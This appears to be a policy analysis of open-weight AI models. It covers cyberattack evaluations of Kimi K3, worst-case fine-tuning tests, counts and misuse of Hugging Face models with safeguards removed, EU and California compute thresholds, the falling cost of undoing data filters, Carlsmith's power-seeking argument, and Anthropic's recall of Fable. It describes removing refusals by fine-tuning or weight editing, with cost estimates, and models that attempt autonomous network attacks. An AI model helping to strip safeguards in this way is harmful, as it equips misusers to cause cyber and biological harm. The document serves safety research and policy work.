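In one test, models had to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, whereas the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

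The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a company that actively defends its network.

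Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies tested the model as Moonshot offered it, and their assessment mentions no fine-tuned version. This may matter less for cyberattacks than it would for biology. Fine-tuning to remove refusals adds little when a model already attempts the tasks, and OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that extra training on hacking may not add much either. But that was one model in 2025, with a small set of practice challenges, so Kimi K3's scores are best read as a minimum. The assessment also doesn't cover biology, where OpenAI found that fine-tuning made a large difference.

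An earlier CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2 had the same gap. CAISI tested the model's safeguards only against manipulative prompts, and noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards no matter how well those safeguards perform in such tests.

Kimi K3 was also a harder case than Inkling under the added-risk standard, because it was clearly better at cyberattacks than the best open model the agencies had tested before it. Moonshot published the weights anyway, under a licence that, according to TechInformed, lets users modify the model. Developers who compare their own models with the best public one can now use Kimi K3 instead of GLM-5.2, so completing the simulated attack once in ten attempts no longer counts as an advance.

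### Designing a better worst-case test

The budget for a worst-case test should match what a serious misuser could spend. OpenAI assumed at least a million dollars, which is generous given that many of the recoveries described earlier cost less than $100. Testers should also report results at several levels of spending, because if scores for dangerous capabilities were still rising when the budget ran out, an adversary with more money or patience would get further.

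They should also be careful about assuming that misusers lack technical skill. To demonstrate Inkling, Thinking Machines had the model fine-tune itself to write without the letter "e". Inkling prepared the data, wrote and ran the training job on Tinker, and evaluated the result. Training a model to do laboratory work well is far harder, but the number of people who can do ordinary fine-tuning is growing.

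The developer should restore any data it filtered out, since an outsider may be able to find the same material. It should also consider private data that a well-funded laboratory might hold, and give the fine-tuned model good software tools. OpenAI used fairly basic tools and acknowledged that more elaborate ones had improved results in other studies.

Outside testers need access to the fine-tuned versions as well as the shipped model, enough time to change the experiment, and the freedom to publish what they find. The non-profit SecureBio worked with OpenAI on tests of the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which is a stronger check than reviewing a description of the method. Few outsiders could repeat the whole exercise at their own expense. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits for work on open-weight safety, at most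 a twentieth of the budget OpenAI had in mind. Outside testers also need to know in advance which result would stop the release. Otherwise a developer can decide the scores are acceptable after seeing them.

Testers should also repeat the fine-tuning and count the most dangerous result, as Qi and colleagues did with tamper-resistant models. OpenAI calculated its margins of error by resampling the test results, which accounts for random variation in the tests but not in the training.

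Developers would have to repeat the whole test for each new model, and again if better training methods appeared between the test and the release. A staged release like Inkling 2 Small's leaves time for this, although a week is short compared with the 14 working days OpenAI allowed for changes to its gpt-oss experiments. Testing after the weights are public can still warn defenders and inform the next release, but it comes too late to keep the tested model closed.

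## Modified models in circulation, and who answers for them

People who modify an open-weight model often post the result on the site where they found the original. For language models that site is usually Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. A search there for a well-known model returns the developer's version along with other people's derivatives, including compressed copies for laptops, versions tuned for a particular language, and versions that answer requests the original refuses.

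### How many there are

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed, according to an article on the news site Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). That is at most about 0.3% of the models on the site. Some of their makers used fine-tuning, while others edited the weights directly, without any training.

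Uploaders choose these labels themselves, so the count misses unlabelled models and may include some that are mislabelled. Two earlier studies used broader definitions and found higher numbers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched names, tags and descriptions for a list of terms and found 8,608 repositories, the project pages that usually hold one model each. Its terms included "roleplay", which probably matched some models whose refusal behavior nobody had changed.

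Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, instead mapped which models people had made from which others, and with what data, then used about 1,200 known models without safeguards to find more. Their program identified 11,598 such models among the 17,104 on the map. The researchers checked a random sample of 84, and all of them lacked safeguards. But the total includes base models that never had refusal training, among them the most downloaded model on the list, with more than 19 million downloads. Since the three counts measure different things, they can't show whether the number of modified models is rising or falling.

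The labels do seem to reflect a real difference in behavior. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests and found that they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. These rates measure how willing the models were to answer, not how competent their answers were.

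The same study found that the top 5% of uploaders received more than 60% of the downloads. More than half of the repositories used a file format designed for ordinary home computers. Download counts overstate the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a new machine may download it again. Hugging Face doesn't publish per-person figures.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, someone can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for any of these purposes, so the policy doesn't clearly cover most of the 6,500 models.

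Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, as the archived text in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* shows. But Lin and colleagues write that it acts against models without safeguards only when users report them. Anyone can report a model from its page. According to Hugging Face's help page *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Another version from the same uploader stayed on the site, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Several models from other uploaders that were advertised for cyberattacks also stayed up. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left the others.

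When a rule depends on what a model is designed for, the site has to judge mostly by the description, which an uploader can rewrite in a minute without changing the weights. The site could test the models instead, but that would take a lot of computing, and the site would still have to decide how much compliance to allow.

GitHub, the main site for sharing software, has a more explicit policy for security material that both attackers and defenders can use. It permits such material and assumes good intentions, but reserves the right to restrict a particular item in rare cases of very widespread abuse. This approach suits code that demonstrates a flaw, because defenders can learn from it what to repair. It suits a model without refusals less well, because defenders can use the model to look for flaws but don't learn of any from its publication.

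### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, published *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*. The report covers almost 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests based on real terrorist uses. Two of the models were modified, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

Removing a model's safeguards made a large difference, but the unmodified models weren't reliable either. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and about a third gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Assuming every model received the same number of requests, the 25 unmodified ones fully refused about 61% of them. Whether a model was open or closed mattered less than whether its safeguards had been removed. Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight one, ranked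 safest.

The pilot was small. Each request was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the requests covered 26 of the 151 uses on the organisation's list. The results for the unmodified models are probably a minimum, since a persistent user could get more out of them. Two modified models are too few to represent thousands, and the press release doesn't include separate scores for their unmodified versions or figures for how often the modified models' answers were accurate.

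### Legitimate uses

People can have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. Security staff need to write attack code to test whether their own systems can withstand it, and a model trained to refuse such requests can't distinguish them from criminals. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says unrestricted models naturally attract criminals but accepts that they are also effective tools for professionals who investigate vulnerabilities, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Transformer article.

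Needless refusals are a more ordinary complaint. A toxicologist who asks about lethal doses, or a novelist who asks how a character would forge a will, has a reason to look for another model if the first one declines. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. However, the developer has an interest in saying so, and nobody has surveyed the people who download these models.

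Safety researchers also need modified models. OpenAI and Thinking Machines suppressed refusals in their own models to estimate the worst case before release, and Tech Against Terrorism needed two modified models for its comparison.

Some of the refusals developers train into models have little to do with safety. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity reported that the model reasoned as well as before. Technically, this was the same as removing any other refusals, so a general rule against removing them would have prohibited R1 1776 too. A rule-maker would have to say which refusals people may remove.

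Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits of models without safeguards outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose work helped establish how refusal operates inside a model, told Stokel-Walker he felt torn. He reportedly favours a middle way, in which users could customise a model without removing nearly all its limits.

### Evidence of misuse

Lin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what people do with these models. In seven directories of AI tools, they found 52 web applications that ran on models without safeguards. They found another 229 applications on GitHub and 32 listings in three underground forums. The web applications offered erotic role-play, unrestricted chat, malicious code and help with hacking. Some of the sexual content involved children. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99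 a month.

This is good evidence that people build services on such models and that some of those services are criminal. The evidence on hacking is much thinner, because there were only 32 listings and an application that offers malicious code may produce code that doesn't work. The listings do show some organisation, since experienced members were teaching newcomers to build substitutes for the malicious chatbots that others sell. The researchers did not trace any of this to a victim.

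Tech Against Terrorism keeps a record of more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The organisation doesn't say how many of them, if any, involved a modified model. Some or all of the attackers may have used ordinary chatbots, which readily helped in the pilot.

The strongest evidence on cyberattacks comes from laboratory tests of what the models can do. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that it could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. A criminal could probably use such a model, but these tests don't show that anyone has.

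The evidence is strong for sexual content, moderate for criminal services and weak for serious attacks that depended on a modified model. The lack of strong evidence for such attacks is less reassuring than it would be for a hosted service, because people who run a model on their own computers leave no record with a provider, and an investigator who finds malware can rarely tell which model produced it.

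It is also unclear how much harm removing the public copies would prevent. Woodward acknowledges that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves. The copies on Hugging Face matter more for people who could not do this or would not bother.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

A person who commits a crime with a model's help is liable under ordinary criminal law. The harder legal question is whether someone who modifies and posts a model has any duties before a crime occurs.

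The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, to document the model and, if it is among the most capable, to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The modification must lead to a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", as quoted by PYMNTS, a business news site.

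According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines presume that a change is significant if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

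The legal fine-tuning run described earlier comes nowhere near this. Pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is

7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 2.4 × 10²³

Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens took 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, one 50,000th of the threshold. The run on 10 billion tokens took 4.8 × 10²⁰, or one 500th. To cross the threshold, the firm would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $490,000. Someone who edits the weights without training uses almost no training compute.

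A well-funded misuser could also stay below the compute threshold. One million dollars, the low end of the budget in OpenAI's worst-case study, buys roughly 4.9 × 10²³ operations at the speed assumed earlier. The fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly seven times as many.

The high threshold makes sense because thousands of businesses fine-tune models, and requiring each one to document a contract-drafting assistant as if it had built the model from scratch would serve little purpose. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification changes its safety. Removing a model's refusals takes less computing than teaching it contract law and may affect safety far more.

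The underlying test mentions systemic risk as well as computing, so the Commission could perhaps argue that removing a very capable model's safeguards counts as a significant change even if it takes little computing power. The numerical threshold in the guidelines would not support that argument.

Someone who did become a provider in this way would have fairly light duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the obligations cover only the modification. It adds that the threshold doesn't apply to the original provider, whose own fine-tuned versions always count as the same model. OpenAI, for example, could not avoid responsibility for a model by training it further and calling it new.

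A company can also become a provider without modifying a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if a developer has explicitly excluded use of its model in the EU and another company builds it into a product for the European market, the second company becomes the provider. This could apply to businesses that build products on foreign open-weight models, but it doesn't apply to a person who merely uploads a modified one.

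The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the Commission's powers, which include evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These powers suit companies with offices and revenue but would be hard to use against someone known only by a username.

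### California's way of counting

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses a compute threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model meets the definition.

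The rule prevents developers from avoiding the law by splitting up their training, but it does little about modifications by outsiders. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing that the person or company has used or intends to use, so someone who fine-tunes a frontier model for $10 doesn't appear to be responsible for the computing that went into the original. The legal fine-tuning run would have to be about 20 million times larger to reach 10²⁶ operations. Many of the law's main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

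Under both laws, the original developer is responsible for the model as released, and someone who cheaply removes its safeguards usually has no duties as a developer or provider.

### Where rules could apply

Lawmakers who wanted to change this could place duties on any of four parties.

| Party | What it could do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Test the worst case, filter data, delay or withhold the weights | Anything people do after downloading |
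| Modifier | Test and document the change, keep some refusals | Copies that others have already made |
| Hosting site | Label, restrict or remove models | Copies on other sites and private computers |
| Company running the model | Check customers, filter requests, watch for abuse | People who run the model themselves |

The developer has the most information and money, but it must act before anyone misuses the model. Making it liable for every derivative would probably end most open releases, including those of models whose derivatives do little harm. A duty to run a serious worst-case test is easier to justify, because the developer can comply with it in advance.

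It seems fair to hold modifiers responsible, since they remove the safeguards, but many are anonymous and few could afford careful testing. Licences already set terms for modifiers and the people who use their models. Lin and colleagues found that, of the models without safeguards that applications ran on, at least 25.5% were being used in breach of their licences, which suggests that unenforced licences have limited force. A legal duty might work better on companies such as Perplexity, which publish modified models under their own names.

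A hosting site can act after publication and without knowing who the modifier is. Because a few uploaders account for most downloads, it could greatly reduce the supply by reviewing a few hundred accounts. It also has options short of removal, such as checking the identity of people who want a particular model. Tech Against Terrorism considers distribution and evaluation the right places to intervene, and says it doesn't want a ban on open models.

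Removal works less well once people expect it. In 2025 the site Civitai announced a ban on image models of real people, which users had been using to make non-consensual pornography. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Language models spread similarly. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they had identified were also on at least one of five other platforms. A rule for one site would therefore move some traffic elsewhere, although casual users might not follow the models to another site.

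Companies that run models for others can see the requests, as can providers of fine-tuning APIs. In October 2025 a rule for these companies would have changed little, because people mostly ran modified models at home and the large services rarely offered open-weight models without safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one such model among the 529 on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models.

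That is practical for a model with 14 billion parameters, but hardly for one as large as Inkling. Most people who want to use a modified version of a model that size will have to rent machines or pay someone who has them. Duties on hosting companies would therefore cover a larger share of the use of the largest models, which are generally the most capable, than of the small models that make up most downloads. Criminals could still use a hosting company in a country without such rules.

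## How long a cost barrier lasts

Published weights stay public, and a copy saved in 2026 will still run in 2030. The cost of undoing their safeguards falls as chips improve and people find better training methods. A developer who relies on this cost as a barrier therefore needs to know how long it will stay high.

### Size, time and recovery cost

The forum post that put the cost of undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* at about $200 also offers a simple model of how recovery cost varies with size and time. For a model with N parameters, the cost today is

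C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ

where C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters. The exponent k sets how steeply the cost rises with size. With k at 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to restore, and with k at 2 it costs a hundred times as much. If costs fall by a factor of g each year, the cost after t years is C/gᵗ.

The post uses two values for g. One is 1.4, an estimate of how many times as much computing a dollar buys as it did a year earlier. The other is 4.2, based on the added assumption that better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year.

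Suppose a developer wants a safeguard to cost at least $10,000 to undo for the next three years. At the slower rate, costs fall by a factor of 1.4³, or 2.7, so the safeguard must cost about $27,000 to undo today. At the faster rate, they fall by a factor of 4.2³, or 74, so it must cost about $740,000. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* costs less than a hundredth of even the lower amount to undo.

### How fast costs are falling

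Even the faster rate could be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviews estimates of how fast the computing needed to train a model to a given level is falling. They range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, looks at how cheaply later models match an existing one and estimates 60-fold a year.

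The table shows what each rate would mean for a safeguard. The last two rows leave out any fall in the price of computing.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost needed today to stay above $10,000 for three years | Time for a $100,000 barrier to fall to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | $27,000 | 6.8 years |
| 4.2-fold | $740,000 | 19 months |
| 10-fold | $10 million | 12 months |
| 60-fold | $2.2 billion | 7 months |

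These rates probably exaggerate how fast recovery costs fall, because all but the first include progress in training new models from scratch. Someone restoring an ability in an existing model can't use a better network design, because the model's design is fixed, but they can use better fine-tuning methods and better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. The true rate for recovery is therefore probably above 1.4 but below the rate for new models, and nobody seems to have measured it.

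In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the part due to better algorithms from the prices companies charge for running models. The price of a given level of performance on difficult tests fell five- to tenfold a year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms. This agrees with the assumption behind the 4.2 figure, but it concerns the cost of using a model, which can fall even if the cost of training one doesn't change.

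Even the hardware trend is unreliable over short periods. Older chips normally get cheaper when newer ones arrive, but a shortage of newer chips pushed the rental price of an H100 from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September, according to a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). A shortage can prolong a cost barrier, but a developer can hardly plan on one.

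### Testing the effect of size

The other unknown in the model is k, and the protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Restoring a filtered model's ability to fill gaps in viral proteins took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. For any two sizes,

k = ln(C₂/C₁) / ln(N₂/N₁)

When model size increased 4.3 times, from 150 million to 650 million parameters, the cost rose by a factor of 9.3 (4.1/0.44) to 15.9 (4.6/0.29). If cost is proportional to model size raised to the power k, then k was about 1.5 to 1.9 over this range. From 650 million to 3 billion parameters, the cost rose by a factor of 3.0 to 5.9, so k was only about 0.7 to 1.2.

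The exponent k is close to 1 if models of different sizes need the same number of tokens to recover, because the computing needed per token grows roughly in proportion to model size. The 3-billion-parameter model used 4.1 times as much computing per token as the 650-million one. With the same number of tokens, its recovery would have taken 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, in the middle of the measured range. The increase from the 150-million model to the 650-million one was steeper because the larger model also needed more tokens.

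The study's test on mutations gives little support for the idea that k shrinks as models grow. In that test, the compute needed rose from 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs at 650 million parameters to 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs at 3 billion, which puts k at 0.9 to 1.6. All these estimates come from three sizes in one model family. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model once, and for gap-filling they checked the largest one at only four points during its recovery. This is very little evidence for predicting the compute needed for a model 100 times larger.

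The estimates help explain why recovery compute, as a share of pretraining compute, rose with model size in the protein models but fell in the text models that Rathi and Radford tested. Every protein model trained on the same number of tokens, so pretraining compute grew roughly in proportion to N, and the share rises if k is above 1. The larger text models trained on proportionally more tokens, so pretraining compute grew roughly as N², and the share falls if k is below 2. A k of 1.5 would produce both trends.

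Rathi and Radford also found that, as model size increased, the share fell faster for models that had unlearned medicine than for models never trained on it. The advantage of filtering over unlearning should therefore grow with size, if the trend continues beyond 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they tested.

The next table shows the costs that the protein exponents would imply for large models, starting from $200 at 7 billion parameters. The $200 comes from a text model and the exponents from protein models, so the table can only illustrate how much the cost depends on k.

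| k | Recovery cost today, 70 billion parameters | Recovery cost today, 700 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 1.2 | $3,200 | $50,000 |
| 1.9 | $16,000 | $1.3 million |

At 70 billion parameters, no value of k in this range reaches the $27,000 needed for the barrier to last three years at the slower rate. At 700 billion, a k of 1.2 is enough for the slower rate but not the faster one. If undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* cost $50 instead of $200, as Maiwald and colleagues calculated, every figure in the table would be a quarter as large, and a k of 1.2 would not be enough at 700 billion parameters either.

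### The ceiling

Nobody has to pay more to undo a safeguard than it would cost to get the same ability in another way. The real barrier is therefore

min(C_recover, C_train, C_other)

where C_recover is the recovery cost, C_train the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, and C_other the cost of using a less restricted model that already exists.

Pretraining a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $47,000 in computing. Even a perfect safeguard on such a model can't create a barrier higher than that today, because someone could train an equivalent model instead. A $47,000 barrier would stay above $10,000 for three years at the slower rate, but would fall to about $630 at the faster rate. No safeguard on a model this small could provide the $740,000 barrier.

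The cost barrier lasts longer for larger models because they cost more to train. According to the forum post, training the genome model Evo 2 cost about $10 million. That would take about 20 years to fall to $10,000 at the slower rate and a little under five at the faster one. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. That would be a twentyfold fall in five years, or about 1.8-fold a year.

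Building a comparable model takes data as well as computing. AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to build. If that collection had been private, cheap chips would have been little help to an outsider. Because it is public, three graduate students were able to build Boltz-1, an open model that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, in four months.

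The ceiling can also be lower than the full training cost. Someone with a single purpose doesn't need a general-purpose model and can train a smaller one on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an early language model's abilities with 3% of the original training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that if training needs keep falling, people could eventually train dangerous models on small computing clusters that no government monitors, or even on a single consumer chip. The safeguards in any particular set of weights would then do little to limit access to dangerous capabilities.

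More often, the cheapest alternative to removing a safeguard is to download a different model. A safeguard that costs $1 million to undo gives no protection if a model of similar ability is available without it. Under the added-risk standard, releasing a model no better than existing ones adds little danger, but its safeguards also do little good. Safeguards that are expensive to remove matter most on a model that is clearly ahead of the public alternatives, and only until the others catch up.

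### Skill as a second barrier

A recovery cost of $80 covers only computing. Until recently, someone who didn't know machine learning would also have had to learn it or pay a specialist, and a few weeks of a specialist's time costs far more than $80. For small models, the need for skill may therefore have been most of the barrier.

Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, used a coding agent to weaken Evo 2's data filter in one weekend for about $760. Righetti and colleagues, who published the case through the research organisation GovAI in 2026, think the current risk of misuse is most likely low because other public models already do better on some of the relevant tasks.

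The case is better evidence that an agent can make up for missing biological knowledge than for missing engineering skill, because Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer. The model's improvement on viruses left out of its fine-tuning was also small enough to be due to chance. A biologist on the team had earlier needed several weeks for similar work, but other researchers had not yet published some useful code, so the two times aren't directly comparable. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the agent's contribution precisely would require a controlled study.

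Still, the need for skill is not a reliable barrier over three years. Companies are deliberately making agents better at this kind of engineering, and the improvement benefits every legitimate user of fine-tuning. Agent developers could slow the loss of this barrier, since most agents run as hosted services. Righetti and colleagues propose that developers test whether their agents help people modify biological models in dangerous ways and limit such help to vetted users. Developers would then have to distinguish harmful projects from ordinary research, which often involves much the same programming.

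### Limits that depend on a model staying as it is

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives a more general reason to worry about limits that don't last. Carlsmith is concerned that advanced AI systems able to make and carry out plans might try to gain power in ways their designers didn't intend. One remedy he considers is limiting what such a system can do instead of perfecting its objectives. People can predict and correct a less capable system more easily, and a system that would struggle to gain or keep power has more reason to cooperate.

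Limiting an AI system's capabilities works only while the system stays limited. A new ability can make a plan attractive to a system that could not have carried it out before, just as a person who learns to break into bank accounts becomes more likely to consider doing it. Anyone who relies on limited capabilities must also prevent improvements that would make the system dangerous. Carlsmith thinks this is easier if the weights stay fixed, although people may want systems that learn as they work.

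He defines an aligned system as one that doesn't pursue aims its designers didn't intend, but this definition doesn't cover direct changes to the weights. He compares such changes to brain surgery: a soldier can count as loyal even if surgery could end that loyalty. He adds, however, that developers will ultimately have to make sure that changing the weights doesn't produce a system that seeks power either.

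The fine-tuning experiments support the conditional part of this argument. Fine-tuning, which Carlsmith compares to brain surgery, is routine for published weights, and in the protein models it reversed a limit for less than $80. A provider can keep a hosted model's weights fixed or control how they change, so a limit on that model is more likely to last. Even with fixed weights, a filtered model can still answer from a passage that someone gives it, and better software around a model can raise its performance without any training.

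The experiments don't test Carlsmith's main concern. In all of them, a person deliberately restored the ability, with some effort. The experiments measured whether the model could again predict viral proteins or answer questions about biology, and a model can regain such abilities without forming plans of its own. The results are evidence that limits on capability are easy to reverse, which is one step in his argument, but not that reversing them makes a system seek power.

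Carlsmith also expects strong incentives to make the leading systems more capable, which would leave any safety strategy based on weak systems obsolete. He thinks the important question is whether success with limited systems can lead to a strategy that still works for stronger ones. For example, developers might use fairly capable but safe systems to find better safety methods, though he warns that those systems might not produce an adequate plan.

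### Withdrawing a hosted model

A provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a US export-control order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026. The order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers the same day.

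Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had never claimed the safeguards were unbreakable. It had tried to make any way past them either narrow in its effects or very expensive to find, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop successful attempts. These safeguards were also a cost barrier, but Anthropic could monitor them and respond when someone got through.

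The company could also raise the barrier again. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites a company source who said Anthropic had added a safeguard against the technique. The government first let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. The Commerce Department reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed.

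None of this would have been possible with published weights, because Anthropic could not have switched off or updated other people's copies. The cost of getting past a hosted model's safeguards can rise after release, whereas for a particular set of published weights it can rise only when computing becomes more expensive.

The ability to withdraw a model also creates risks. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been using the recalled model, and that the evidence it had seen showed only a narrow technique for finding a few minor, already known flaws. It also said other companies' models could do the same. If that is right, the recall caused a lot of disruption and provided very little protection. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, asked how the government would handle equally dangerous models from China with fewer safeguards. A government can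 order a company to switch off its servers, but it has no equivalent way to stop people from using a foreign model they have already downloaded.

### Buying time

A barrier that will certainly fail can still be worth having if something better replaces it first. Righetti and colleagues want governments to require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Screening happens before a digital design is made into physical DNA, so it would work regardless of which model produced the design. If a country needs three years to set this up, a barrier that lasts those three years covers the period when a dangerous order would be most likely to get through, and its failure in the fourth year matters much less.

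People who work on computer security already accept this reasoning. Someone who finds a flaw in a program commonly gives its maker up to 90 days to repair it before publishing the details. Righetti and colleagues offered AI companies and government institutes a similar delay before publishing their own result. The delay gives defenders a head start, even though it doesn't remove the flaw. Filtering also adds little to the cost of training, so even a modest delay could justify it.

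The 90-day rule works because one company has a specific repair to make by a set date. No one has that responsibility when a developer publishes a model with a temporary safeguard, so the time may pass without a repair. More than 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests before the release of biological models, but according to Righetti and colleagues, developers have carried them out for fewer than 2.5% of releases. Better safeguards for the models themselves also take time to develop, and they need broad adoption because everyone could instead use a single capable model that lacked them.

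The cost of restoring an ability also deters far fewer people than one might expect, because only one person has to pay it. If someone spends $27,000 to restore an ability and posts the result, others can download it for free. Those most able to cause serious harm with biology would also need a laboratory and materials, and a group that can afford those is unlikely to be deterred by another $10,000.

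A temporary barrier can still be useful despite these objections. A developer who would publish the weights anyway should still filter the data, because a delay is better than none and the filter prevents accidents. The objections are much stronger when a developer would publish the weights only because of the barrier, since that developer would be accepting a permanent risk in return for temporary protection. Such a release makes sense only if the developer can name the defence that will replace the barrier and has good reason to expect it to be working before the barrier fails.
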